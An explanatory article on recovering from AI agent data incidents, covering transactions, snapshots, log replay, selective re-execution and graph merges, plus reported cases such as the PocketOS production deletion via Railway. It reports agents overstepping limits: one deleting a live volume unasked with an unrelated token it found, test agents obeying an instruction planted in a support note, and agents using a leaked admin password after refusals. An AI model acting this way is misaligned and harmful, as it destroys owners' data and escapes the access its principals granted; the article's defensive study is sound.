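# Recovering from AI agent data incidents: rollback, disclosure and least privilege

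## What kinds of damage can an AI agent do to data?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. A shop might connect one to its order database and email system so it can look up a late parcel and write to the customer about it. The agent needs a token for each connection. A token is a digital credential, such as a database login, that gives its holder certain rights in a service.

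Agents that hold such tokens have damaged real data. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes several cases, including a coding agent's deletion of the live database at the company PocketOS in April 2026. Some damage can be reversed if an older copy of the data exists. Other damage can only be compensated for, with a new action that offsets the earlier one without erasing that it happened, and some cannot be undone at all. Which applies depends mostly on where the effects of the agent's actions ended up.

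### How a tool call reaches a database

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program turns some of that text into requests and feeds the answers back. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that acts for a user by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. In the paper's example, a user asks for a summary of recent e-mails about an event, saved as a text file. The agent has to search the mailbox, open messages and write to the disk. Each step is a tool call, which is one request by the agent to an outside program.

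One standard for this traffic is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describe it as a consistent way for models and agents to discover and use outside tools and data. The specification page Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the order of events:

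1. The client, which is the program around the model, asks a server which tools it offers. The server returns a list with a name, a description and the permitted inputs for each tool.
2. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs.
3. The client sends the tool's name and the inputs to the server.
4. The server does the work and returns a result, which the client passes to the model. The model may then pick another tool.

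The specification also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but the protocol works without this safeguard.

One of the sample tools on that page runs queries on a cloud database. Its two inputs are a region and a free-text query in SQL, the usual language for giving commands to a database. An agent would therefore submit a query that deletes last week's orders through the same text input as one that counts them.

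Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the client must attach the token to every web request it sends to the server. The server must check that the token is valid and was issued for this server. If the token does not grant the permission that the operation needs, the server should refuse with an error code and name the missing permission. Authorization is optional in the protocol, and a tool that runs on the same machine as the agent should take its credentials from the local environment instead. The database usually runs its own check as well, based on the permissions of the user account that the server connects with.

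A tool call request contains the tool's name, the inputs and some technical details about the client. Neither the server nor the database receives the user's task, unless the model happens to copy it into an input. So they can only check whether the token allows the call, not whether it fits what the user asked for.

Kaya and colleagues built a test shop and asked agents to summarise the five newest support notes, a task that requires only reading. One of the notes contained a planted instruction, and some of the agents obeyed it and deleted the shop's cancelled orders, which their login allowed them to do. On PostgreSQL, a widely used database, original records were permanently lost in 21 of 432 trials under the default login, and 11 of those 21 involved this summarising task.

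The wording of a task influences what the model tries, but it does not limit what a call can do once the model has made it. An agent can also have more access than the staff who set it up believe, because it may come across other credentials while it works. Kaya and colleagues gave agents restricted logins but left an administrator's password in one of the shop's tables. In 24 of 4,032 trials the agent read the password and used it, mostly after the database had refused a request. These were small models that run on a laptop, so the rates are weak evidence about commercial agents. The mechanism still applies to commercial agents, because a database will carry out a permitted deletion whichever model wrote it.

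The standard precaution is least privilege, which means giving a program only the rights its current task needs, for only as long as it needs them. An agent that summarises support notes would get permission only to read those notes.

### Stored state, disclosure and outside actions

Security specialists usually assess data by its integrity, availability and confidentiality. Integrity means the data is correct and complete, and nobody has altered it without authority. Availability means the people who need the data can get it. Confidentiality means only those entitled to the data have received it. The distinction matters for recovery because restoring a copy helps a lot with integrity and availability but does nothing for confidentiality.

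An agent can damage stored state, which is the case most people think of. An agent that overwrites delivery addresses harms integrity, because the orders are still there but are wrong. An agent that deletes orders harms availability, and also integrity, because the remaining set is incomplete. Wrong values can be the worse problem, because a missing order tends to produce an error that somebody notices, while a parcel with a wrong address is delivered to the wrong house.

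Whether anyone can undo such a change depends first on the commit, the moment at which a database makes a group of changes permanent and visible to others. Before the commit, the database can cancel the whole group and the stored data stays as it was. After it, recovery usually needs older material from somewhere:

- A snapshot is a copy of stored state at one moment.
- A log is the database's running record of changes, in order. With a suitable starting copy, staff can replay it up to a chosen point.
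- A backup is a copy that an organisation keeps so that it can restore the data if the original is lost or damaged. A snapshot can serve as one, though it gives poor protection if the same token that deletes the database can delete the snapshot too.

Rollback, in the broad sense, is any return of stored state to an earlier version.

Kaya and colleagues tested how much this preparation matters by running a fixed set of scripted mistakes, without a model, on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. Without preparation, none of the four could undo a committed mistake. With the minimum backup that each vendor's documentation describes, the researchers recovered every lost row that the experiment tracked. The conditions were more favourable than a working shop ever has, because the backup dated from just after the data was loaded and no real customer had written anything between the backup and the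 mistake. Restoring the data also does not make up for the hours when it was missing.

Disclosure, in which information reaches someone not entitled to it, differs from other kinds of damage because the data itself need not change. If an agent e-mails one customer's address to another customer, the database may be unchanged, with every order still correct and available. Restoring last night's copy would not help, because the other customer would still have the address. *Data Confidentiality* (Fisher, Craft and colleagues, 2024), a NIST guide to data breaches, counts leaks and spills as losses of confidentiality alongside deliberate theft. ExecutiveGov lists accidental e-mail, ransomware and lost laptops among the incidents the guide covers.

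*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) counts sending information to an inappropriate recipient as a failure, even if the information would not be sensitive in isolation. It also lists fetching or passing on more data than the task requires. An overly broad query may harm nobody at the time, but it gives the agent more data that a later careless message could expose.

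The remaining kind of damage comes from outside actions, which are effects in a system or on a person that the recovering organisation does not control. For example, once a refund has reached a customer's bank, the shop cannot get the money back by restoring its own database to an earlier state. Integrity, availability and confidentiality describe information, so they fit this case badly. A mistaken refund can leave every record accurate, because the payment shown in the books did happen.

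Sometimes the outside effect is damage to someone else's data. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations its models may have affected, and that some of its agents had modified third-party websites. The owner of such a website suffers a loss of integrity and may well have a backup, but the organisation that ran the agent cannot restore the site by restoring its own systems.

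One tool call can cause more than one of these kinds of damage. An e-mail is an outside action as soon as it is sent. If it contains the wrong person's details, it is also a disclosure. If the agent then marks the order as "customer informed", the database has a wrong row as well. Recovery has to deal with each effect separately.

### Why recovery starts from the effects

The same damage can have different causes. Often the agent has made an error. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) describes one that is easy to miss, in which the model joins two tables on the wrong key. The query runs and the result looks valid, but the rows are mismatched, so one customer's name might appear beside another customer's address. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes a related problem, in which an agent can give a tool invented input that the tool then acts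 on, whereas a chatbot's invention produces a false sentence.

In other incidents, the agent follows a misleading instruction that someone has hidden in its input, as with the planted support note. This is called prompt injection. A thief who has the agent's token may also do the damage without the agent's involvement, because a service that accepts a token from whoever presents it gives the thief the same access as the rightful holder. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack in which a malicious text file led an AI service to expose a user's session token, which let the attacker take over the account.

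In all of these cases, restoring a deleted row requires the same older copy. The cause matters for stopping the incident, since a thief with a working token can carry on, and for preventing the next one. But staff can establish what changed before they know why. Kaya and colleagues scored their trials by comparing the state of each database before and after, without relying on the agent's own account.

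Sometimes repairs begin while the cause is still disputed. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* describes how a Swedish reality series lost its finished edit. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent had deleted it. The broadcaster cited human factors and a failed backup system but did not entirely rule out AI. The production team had to cut the season again from the surviving raw footage.

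### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are invented. An online shop's support agent, which can write to the order database, send e-mail and issue refunds, goes wrong one morning.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The shop's systems take the last snapshot of the order database. |
| From 10:00 | The agent wrongly changes 4,000 rows and deletes 600. |
| From 10:00 | It sends 300 e-mails, each containing another customer's details. |
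| From 10:00 | It issues 40 wrong refunds. |
| 10:00 to 11:30 | Customers place 500 genuine orders. |
| 11:30 | Staff notice. |

A bad join between two tables would be enough to produce e-mails like these, but at 11:30 nobody at the shop knows the cause.

The snapshot holds the order database as it was at 02:00, eight hours before the trouble began. It lacks the 500 genuine orders and any other legitimate changes that customers and staff have made since then. The shop needs to find out whether it can restore its 4,600 damaged rows without losing those orders, and whether any of the new orders contain a wrong figure because they used a row the agent had already altered, such as a price.

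The shop has no access to the inboxes that received the e-mails, and staff do not know who has read the messages or passed them on. The shop has to work out whom it must tell, and whether a recipient's promise to delete the message makes a difference. It may be able to ask for the refunded money back, but it has to establish from whom. It also has to work out what its books will show if it restores a version of the database from before the 40 payments, which still stand.

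The agent's token still works at 11:30, and somebody also has to decide what to do in the next few minutes. The damaged database may be the best record of which changes came from the agent and which from customers, and a hasty restore could overwrite it. Later the shop will have to ask why a support agent could delete 600 orders.

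## What can restoring a database or graph undo?

At 11:30 the shop has 4,600 damaged rows and 500 genuine new orders in the same database. Restoring the old rows is fairly easy if a copy exists, but it is harder to do without losing the new orders. Recovery methods differ mainly in what must be in place beforehand and in what happens to work others did after the mistake.

### Cancelling a transaction

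A transaction is a group of changes that a database commits together. Before the commit, PostgreSQL's ROLLBACK command discards every update the transaction has made. Nobody has to save anything in advance, because the database keeps what it needs to undo them.

ROLLBACK cannot undo changes once they are committed. According to the PostgreSQL manual, running it outside a transaction produces a warning and has no other effect, so the damaged data remains.

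When an agent changes data, it is often too late to roll back the change sooner than one would expect. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested six tools that an agent can call through MCP, three for SQLite databases and three for Git, a program that keeps earlier versions of files. They ran 16 scenarios with two small made-up texts each, for a total of 32 observations. The SQLite tool for changing data committed each update before it returned a result, so when the researchers then sent a ROLLBACK, there was no open transaction to cancel and both updates stayed in place.

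A tool like this one makes the change permanent before the model, or a person reading along, can detect a problem.

A developer could instead have the tool keep one transaction open over several calls and commit only after a check. Cancelling would then undo all of the changes. But an open transaction usually locks the rows it has changed, so anyone else who needs to change them has to wait. The shop took 500 orders in 90 minutes, about one every 11 seconds, so its agent could not keep many rows locked for long.

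### Writing back saved values

After the commit, staff can still reverse a change by writing the old values back as a new change, if they have a saved copy of those values. For example, the tool might copy each row before changing it.

The danger is that they overwrite somebody's later work. Suppose the agent changed the address on an order from Mill Lane to Hill Road. At 10:40 the customer noticed and entered a third address, where she now wants the parcel. If staff write back Mill Lane at noon, they destroy her correction. A conditional update avoids this by changing the row only if it still contains what the agent wrote:

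`UPDATE orders SET address = 'Mill Lane' WHERE id = 812 AND address = 'Hill Road';`

The command changes one row if nobody has edited the address since, but if the customer has corrected it, the command matches no rows and her correction stays.

Waghmare and Sufi tested a conditional update on SQLite. It restored the old value in both cases where nobody else had written to the database, and in both cases where a later edit had changed a different row. In the two cases where a later edit had changed the same row, the update matched no rows and the later value remained. A person then has to decide what that row should contain.

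The method fails if the tool did not save the old values, so a well-designed tool cancels the change if it cannot save them. Deletions need more preparation than updates. To restore one of the 600 deleted orders, the shop needs the complete row and any rows in other tables that the database deleted with it, such as the items in the order.

When an agent has added something, reversing the change means deleting it. Waghmare and Sufi had a tool create a table and then deleted it. With a plain table, the contents of the database returned to their starting state in both cases. With a table that numbers its rows automatically, the deletion left behind a harmless, empty internal table that had not been there before.

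The result was more worrying when somebody had added a row to the new table in the meantime, because deleting the table erased that row in both cases. The database then matched its original state, so a test that only compares the states before and after would have counted this as a perfect recovery. Kaya and colleagues scored their trials in roughly this way, which was reasonable for a test shop without customers but would be unsuitable for one that is open.

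### Delaying a deletion

Some services do not delete data straight away. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes how the cloud hosting company Railway handles the deletion of a volume, which is the virtual disk that holds a database's files. The service first checks that the user has access and, for a destructive change, that the user is an administrator. It also asks for a second login factor if the user has set one up. Then it does the following:

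1. It marks the volume with a deletion time 48 hours ahead.
2. It e-mails the administrators.
3. It waits until someone cancels or the time runs out.
4. If someone cancels, it removes the mark and restores the volume. Otherwise it detaches the volume from the programs that use it and destroys the data on the disk.

The data has to remain intact for those two days, so the customer does not need to have saved a copy. But the delay only protects against requests that take this route. In the code that Abdelwahab published, the calling program can choose to switch on the delay. If it doesn't, or if the request lacks a user or the identifier of the change, the function deletes the volume immediately. The delay also doesn't help if nobody reads the e-mail.

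The shop's incident would not have triggered this mechanism, because the agent deleted rows rather than the volume. But an application can apply the same idea to rows. It marks an order as deleted, hides it, and leaves a separate program to delete it permanently some weeks later. Staff could then restore the 600 orders by clearing the marks, provided the agent's login had no permission to delete rows permanently. The 4,000 changed rows would still need another method, because marking rows as deleted does not preserve values that are overwritten.

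### Restoring a snapshot

If the shop restores its 02:00 snapshot, it loses 9.5 hours of genuine work, including the 500 orders. Restoring may also not repair all the damage. For example, if a customer placed an order at 08:00 and the agent deleted it at 10:05, that order is not in the snapshot.

How much a restore can recover depends on how often snapshots are taken and how long they are kept. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* lists three schedules: daily snapshots kept for six days, weekly snapshots kept for a month, and monthly snapshots kept for three months. A customer that uses all three and discovers damage after ten days can return to the day before the damage only if a weekly or monthly snapshot was taken that day.

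On Railway, wiping a volume also deletes all its snapshots. The guide therefore recommends keeping an exported copy elsewhere, which survives even if someone deletes the whole project.

Restoring a snapshot on Railway removes any newer ones. If the shop's staff take a snapshot of the damaged database at 11:35 to keep the 500 orders safe, and then restore the one from 02:00, the restore removes the 11:35 snapshot. Railway keeps the previous volume, detached from the database, so the orders should still exist, but somebody has to know to look there.

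Many organisations also run replicas, which are live copies of a database on other machines. A replica protects against a broken machine but can't replace a snapshot. According to the documentation for Pigsty, a packaged version of PostgreSQL, an accidental deletion reaches the replicas too. A replica set to run behind the original gives staff some time. When the shop's staff noticed the trouble, a replica with a one-hour delay would have shown the database as it stood at 10:30, which already included half an hour of damage. The delay would have to be longer than 90 minutes to show the database before the damage.

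### Replaying the log to a chosen moment

Point-in-time recovery can restore a database to a point much closer to the mistake. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* explains that the database keeps a log mainly to repair itself after a crash, but an administrator can also restore an older copy of the database's files and replay the log from there. Replay can stop at any point and still leave a consistent database.

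The shop could restore its 02:00 copy and replay the log up to just before 10:00. All 4,600 rows would be correct again, and the shop would lose 1.5 hours of work instead of 9.5, but the lost work would still include the 500 orders. Stopping later would not solve the problem, because from 10:00 onwards the log mixes the agent's changes with the customers' orders. A replay that stopped at 10:45 would bring back some of the orders along with some of the damage.

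Replay requires a copy of the database's files, made beforehand, and an unbroken series of log files reaching back at least to when the copying began. An export made with PostgreSQL's dump tools does not contain enough information. PostgreSQL normally reuses its log files once it no longer needs them for crash repair, so an administrator has to switch on archiving, which first saves each file somewhere else. Railway warns that its customers can return to a time no earlier than the first full copy made after they switch on the recovery feature, so switching it on after a mistake does not help undo that mistake.

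The archive can lag behind the database. PostgreSQL archives a log file only when the file is full, which may take a long time on a quiet system, though an administrator can force a new file every minute or so. The lag matters most when an agent destroys the whole server, because any part of the log not yet archived is lost too. The shop's server still works at 11:30, so the shop should have the log up to that minute.

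PostgreSQL lists some other limits that are easy to overlook:

- Replay does not restore the configuration files, which include the one that controls who may connect. If the agent edited those, the shop needs a separate backup of them.
- Replay takes time, and more of it the older the starting copy is.
- The archived log contains effectively everything in the database. An agent that can read the archive can read all the customer data, whatever restrictions apply to its database login.
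- The method restores everything that the server manages. It cannot restore a single table.

The last of these is less serious if the restore creates a separate database. Railway puts the restored database next to the original, which keeps running. Staff can check the restored data, then either switch to it or copy the rows they need into the live database.

### What a full restore does to later work

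Waghmare and Sufi also used text files to test how later work on the data affects recovery from a mistake. They tried to undo only an agent's edit to a file, which in some cases someone else had edited afterwards.

Researchers compared three procedures for undoing an agent's edit to a file. The first restored the whole file from a copy. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, and otherwise left it for a person to deal with. The third, a three-way merge, compared the file before the agent's edit, after it, and in its current state, so that the program could remove the agent's changes and keep everyone else's. If the two sets of changes overlapped, it left the file as it was.

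The researchers used four small test files and four situations, so there were 48 observations in all. In 12 of them the program could not save a copy beforehand, and it held back the agent's edit. The other 36 came out as follows, with four files in each cell:

| Situation | Restore whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
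| Later edit in another paragraph | Later work erased | Left for a person | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| Later edit on the same line | Later work erased | Left for a person | Left for a person |

Restoring the whole file replaces it with an old copy, so it necessarily erased the later work in all eight cases where there was any. The merge kept the later work in four of those cases. In the other four, it avoided further harm but left the agent's edit in the file, so a person had to finish the repair.

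The Git tests show that a standard undo command can remove the wrong version. Git stores a series of saved versions, and the usual way to undo the newest is to step back by one. Waghmare and Sufi had the agent save a version and then had another contributor save one on top. In both cases, stepping back by one removed the contributor's version from the history and left the agent's in place, though the contributor's file was still on the disk. A simple check that the newest version was the agent's prevented the mistake.

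The same command also failed to fully undo a version the agent had saved to complete a merge of two lines of work. It brought back the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. This happened in both cases, although the command worked perfectly for ordinary versions.

These counts don't measure how often recovery works in practice. The researchers chose the situations to probe particular weaknesses, and the test files were tiny and artificial. The later edits always came one after another, never while the recovery program was writing. In a shop that takes an order every 11 seconds, a customer might change a row between the check and the repair. The researchers also wrote the recovery procedures, and an ordinary agent tool may have none.

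### Removing only the agent's changes

The shop can apply the same idea to its database. It replays the log into a second database, stops just before 10:00, and copies the earlier versions of only the damaged rows into the live database, so the 500 orders stay in place. Conditional updates protect any rows that customers have since corrected. Railway recommends much the same approach when a faulty software release has corrupted some rows.

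But some of those orders may be wrong because they used data that the agent had changed. Suppose the agent cut the price of a kettle from £30 to £3, and a customer then bought one. Correcting the kettle's price does not correct the order, which still has a total of £3. If 35 of the 500 orders depend on damaged rows like this, the other 465 can stay as they are.

To find the 35, the shop has to trace dependencies. An order depends on the agent's change if the transaction that created the order read a value the agent had written. Dependencies can also be indirect: if a program later awarded loyalty points for the £3 order, the points are wrong too. Tracing software starts with the agent's transactions, adds every transaction that read their results, and repeats this for each added transaction until it finds no more. It can then undo everything in this set, rerun the genuine transactions with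 the repaired data, and leave the rest of the database alone.

Ammann, Jajodia and Liu published an approach of this kind for databases in 2002. In *ODAM*, Luenam and Liu describe a version for commercial databases that works while the database is running. It takes a list of malicious transactions from an intrusion detector and repairs the damage from them and from any innocent transactions they affected. The traditional method, according to *Database Recovery from Malicious Transactions*, is to go back to a consistent backup and rerun every non-malicious transaction. The database is unavailable until this is finished, and much of the work may be unnecessary. For the shop, it would mean rerunning 500 orders instead of 35.

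Both methods need an accurate list of the bad transactions. The list is simple to make if the agent has its own database login and the database records which login made each change. It is much harder to make if the agent shares a login with the shop's website. Tracing also requires a record of what each transaction read, but an ordinary recovery log records only changes.

*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes Retro, a research system for Linux computers that collects this missing information. Retro records which programs read and wrote which files, and takes regular snapshots. After an attack, an administrator identifies the action that started it. Retro restores earlier versions of the files that action changed, finds later actions that might have used those files, and reruns them with the repaired versions. It then repeats the process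 for anything those later actions changed.

#### False and missed dependencies

Tracing can miss a dependency, which leaves part of the damage in place, or find a false one, which makes the software undo or repeat legitimate work that the attack did not affect.

False dependencies arise easily because programs read more than they use. Every login on a Linux machine reads the password file, so if an attacker changes one line, a crude trace would treat all later logins as affected. Retro skips a program if the part it used is the same after the repair. In one real attack that changed the administrator's password, Kim and colleagues found that Retro had to repair 7 objects (processes, functions and files) with this check, and 724 without it.

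Retro's developers also compared it with an earlier system called Taser, using six attacks from Taser's own evaluation. When Taser followed every dependency, it undid legitimate work in all six. On its loosest setting, which ignores several kinds of dependency, it missed part of the attack in four. Retro made neither mistake in any of the six, though it needed a person's help in two. These are good results, but the sample is small and the developers were testing their own system.

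The shop could make both mistakes. Every order reads from the price list, so tracing by whole tables would flag all 500 orders. Tracing the individual prices used in each order would find the affected ones. But some effects are not in the database. A customer who saw a wrong "out of stock" label and left has no order to trace, and a member of staff may have copied a wrong address from the screen into a courier's website.

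Rerunning a legitimate action can also cause problems. In one test, an attacker had added an account to the computer before the administrator added one for a legitimate user called Alice. Without the attacker's account, rerunning the administrator's command would have given Alice a different user number, and Retro would have had to repeat everything she had done since. Kim and colleagues added a rule to keep her original number. A shop would have a similar problem if rerunning its orders changed the order numbers it had already e-mailed to customers.

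Retro also cannot complete a repair by itself when the repair depends on someone outside the computer. In another test, an attacker replaced the program that handles remote logins, and every later session depended on it. Retro needed the administrator to have each session repeated by hand, which Kim and colleagues concede would be impractical on a real system. The 35 orders at the shop pose the same problem. A program can recalculate the kettle order at £30, but it cannot determine whether the customer would have bought a kettle at that price. The shop has to ask her or accept the loss.

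Recording all this information with Retro made programs take 35% to 127% longer and produced 4 to 150 GB of logs a day. The lower figures came from a website for submitting conference papers, where a spare processor core removed almost all the slowdown. These measurements are from 2010, so the storage would cost far less today, but the shop would still have to start recording before anything went wrong. Without such records, its staff can compare the price in each of the 500 orders with the price list in the restored copy. This would catch the kettle, but not every possible dependency.

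For the shop, the options compare as follows:

| Method | Damaged rows repaired | Genuine work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the 02:00 snapshot | Those that existed at 02:00 and had not changed since | 9.5 hours, including 500 orders |
| Replay the log to just before 10:00 | All 4,600 | 1.5 hours, including 500 orders |
| Remove only the agent's changes | All 4,600, except where someone has since changed the row | None, but 35 of the 500 orders need correcting |

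The losses in the table apply to the restored database. If the shop keeps a copy of the damaged one, it can still retrieve the 500 orders from there and re-enter them.

### Deleting and merging in a graph

A graph database stores data as nodes, which represent things such as customers and addresses, and edges, which link them. Staff can restore a complete copy of a graph much as they would restore tables, and they likewise lose any changes made after the copy was taken. Repairing only part of a graph is harder because so much of the information is in the links.

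Suppose the shop also keeps a graph that connects its customers with their addresses, payment cards and orders. An edge needs a node at each end, so when the agent deletes a customer's node, the database must either delete all of that customer's edges too or refuse the deletion. A single command may remove one node and a dozen edges. If staff later restore only the node, the customer will still be disconnected from their addresses, cards and orders.

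To undo the deletion properly, the shop needs a record of every edge, including its type, its direction and any data stored on it. Even then, an edge can't be restored if someone has since deleted the node at its other end. The database may also give the restored node a different internal identifier, so other systems that stored the old one would no longer find the customer.

#### Inferred edges

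Programs compute some edges from other data. The shop might run a program every hour that links two customers as "same household" if they share an address. At 10:00 the agent writes wrong addresses, and at 11:00 the program links customers who don't live together. At noon staff correct the addresses, but the household links stay because the database stores them as ordinary edges, with no record of which addresses produced them.

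The shop can avoid this if it keeps provenance for each inferred edge, meaning a record of the data and the action that produced it. When a source turns out to be wrong, a program can find the edges that came from it. The record has to include every source, because two customers linked by a wrong address might also share a payment card, and then the edge should stay after the address is corrected.

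Without provenance, the shop can delete all the household links and recalculate them from the repaired data. This works well for a fixed rule like "same address", but less well if a language model produced the links from customers' messages, because a second run may change links that were correct.

#### Merged nodes

Merging two nodes is probably the hardest change to reverse. Companies do it to remove duplicates, for example when one customer has registered twice. Suppose the agent merges two different customers who have the same name and no edge between them. One has 12 neighbours in the graph (addresses, cards, orders and so on), the other has 7, and they share 3. The merged customer has 12 + 7 − 3 = 16 neighbours.

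The merged node doesn't record which customer each neighbour came from. Each of the 16 neighbours could have belonged to the first customer, the second or both, which gives 3<sup>16</sup>, or about 43 million, possible ways to split them. Knowing that the customers had 12 and 7 neighbours isn't enough to recover the original split, because 400,400 possibilities remain. There are 560 ways to choose the 3 shared neighbours and, for each of these, 715 ways to choose the 9 that belonged only to the first customer.

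A person could rule out many of the possibilities by looking at the names on the cards and orders. But the merge may also have erased data on the nodes themselves. If each customer had an e-mail address and the merged node has room for only one, the other has been overwritten.

The merge of the two customer nodes can be reversed if the database recorded which node each edge and value came from. A copy of the graph from before the merge also works for the edges that existed then. But if one of the customers places an order after the merge, the new edge leads to the merged node, and neither the records nor the copy will show which customer it was. Staff will have to work that out from the payment or the login.

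## Did the data come back in the reported deletions?

In three reported cases, an AI agent deleted a live database and the owner got the data back. The databases belonged to PocketOS (April 2026), a project on the coding platform Replit (July 2025), and the education site DataTalks.Club (described by its founder in March 2026). Two of the owners first received wrong information about whether recovery was possible. After a deletion, an owner may not know for days whether a usable copy survived.

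### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder was using the coding program Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account is a post he published on X the day after the deletion, Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. It gives this sequence:

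1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a credential that did not match.
2. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains.
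4. It sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs give the service commands. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

The volume held the production database, the live one that customers depended on. The deletion took nine seconds. When Crane asked why it had happened, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, though a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence.

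Railway confirms the main facts in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab writes that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and that the API treated its request like one from any automated script. He also concedes that a deletion through the API was immediate and could not be undone, while the same deletion through Railway's dashboard had a 48-hour delay.

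### Working from a three-month-old copy

Deleting the volume also appeared to delete its backups, as Railway's documentation warned. The newest other copy Crane could find was three months old, and PocketOS restored it so that its customers could at least use the software.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived at rental offices to collect cars, and the offices had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails. These records survived because they were in other companies' systems. They could show that somebody had paid or booked a date, but not the full reservation.

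Restoring the old copy also left businesses that had signed up within the last three months without accounts in the database, but Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected sorting this out to take weeks.

Railway then recovered the newer data. By then the rental companies had presumably entered new bookings in the old copy, and a database recovered from Friday would not contain them. PocketOS would have had to add those bookings to the recovered database, as the invented shop must do with its 500 genuine orders.

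### Where Crane's and Railway's accounts differ

#### Dates and delay

PocketOS waited roughly two days for its data, though sources differ on the dates. Crane's post puts the deletion on the afternoon of Friday 24 April, and the entry in AI Incident Database's *Railway API* gives the same date. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News report, says Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, "the day after the initial incident", which would move the deletion to Saturday. Crane's date is more reliable because he was writing on Saturday about the previous afternoon. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces his recovery announcement with the date Monday 27 April, perhaps because of a time zone difference.

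Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, also gave the public a much shorter time, saying that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes. They were counting from when the two of them got in touch, and it is unclear when that was. Crane wrote on Saturday that he had alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and he quoted Cooper's reply. Later in the same post, he complained that Cooper had not responded publicly. According to Leib, Cooper wrote on Monday about an incident "we saw yesterday".

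On Saturday, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still had not told Crane whether it could recover anything. He suspected that Railway either couldn't recover the data or had no procedure for trying. Railway spokeswoman Sarah Bedell later told Chandler (*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, 2026) that much of the delay occurred because a support engineer believed somebody was already working on the request.

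If Bedell is right, a usable copy existed all along and most of the outage came from a misunderstanding at the help desk. This is Railway's account of its own conduct, but it is consistent with the restore time. Crane confirms that the restore took only half an hour once the right person was involved.

#### Completeness

Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back with "all their data". Tom's Hardware describes the data as restored "apparently in full". According to PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, Railway recovered "a more recent backup". Any data added after that backup may still be missing, and none of these accounts gives the time of the backup.

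Chandler wrote on 4 May that PocketOS had recovered from the three-month-old copy, with significant gaps. That was true on the Saturday when Crane wrote his post, but Chandler also quoted Railway as saying it had since restored the data. Most likely, nearly everything came back, though PocketOS may have lost some changes made shortly before the deletion.

#### Which copy survived

Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps two kinds of backup. Customers can schedule their own, and Railway also makes "disaster backups" for events such as a data centre fire. It stores these at another site and makes them whether or not the customer has scheduled any backups.

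He adds that the agent's request made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. The request seems to have deleted the entries that list the backups, but at least some of the stored data remained. He doesn't say outright which kind of backup Railway used to restore PocketOS's data, but it was probably the offsite copies, since he mentions them when explaining the rescue. Crane was therefore wrong that three months of data were gone, but the dashboard and the documentation gave him good reason to think so.

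### Railway's change, and customers it did not rescue

Within days, Railway applied the dashboard's 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. A reply in the Railway support forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* confirms that the delay covers the request the PocketOS agent used. Crane noticed his loss within ten minutes, so under the new rule he could have cancelled the deletion himself, without needing anyone at Railway to search for a copy.

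On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer reported deleting the wrong one of two volumes through the same API request (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). The thread does not mention an AI agent, and this may well have been an ordinary human mistake. The volume contained live data, and the customer asked whether Railway's own infrastructure might still hold a copy. The thread ends with a Railway employee's answer that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

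The employee's answer correctly described what the request did to the volume, but a recoverable copy of PocketOS's data survived the same request. Antjanlaban's data may have had no offsite copy, or nobody may have looked for one. A customer who accepts a help desk's first answer may give up on data that still exists.

After the PocketOS rescue, other people began to ask for the same help. In May, docrocket-mad asked Railway for help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, about 20 minutes after a command had deleted a group of tables containing a business's booking, customer and financial records. The customer cited the PocketOS rescue and asked Railway to check its disaster backups.

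According to the reply that the forum marks as the solution, the PocketOS agent had deleted the volume, which is part of Railway's infrastructure, whereas here the volume was intact and the database on it had correctly carried out a valid command. Railway could not reverse individual commands unless the customer had set up backups. The customer had copied the database's files before restarting anything and was trying to recover the tables from the log. Nobody in the thread attributes the command to an agent.

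The invented shop is in this second position, so a hosting company with Railway's policy would not help, and the shop would depend on its own backups.

Railway also refuses requests that come too late. In *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request*, shkumbin repeatedly asked for the restoration of a project deleted about two and a half months earlier, without mentioning an agent. Railway's automated support replied that the company reserves its own recovery tools for failures on its side. An employee then confirmed that Railway cannot restore a user-deleted project after the two-day window. PocketOS got its data back around the two-day mark, so it either received an exception or was just early enough.

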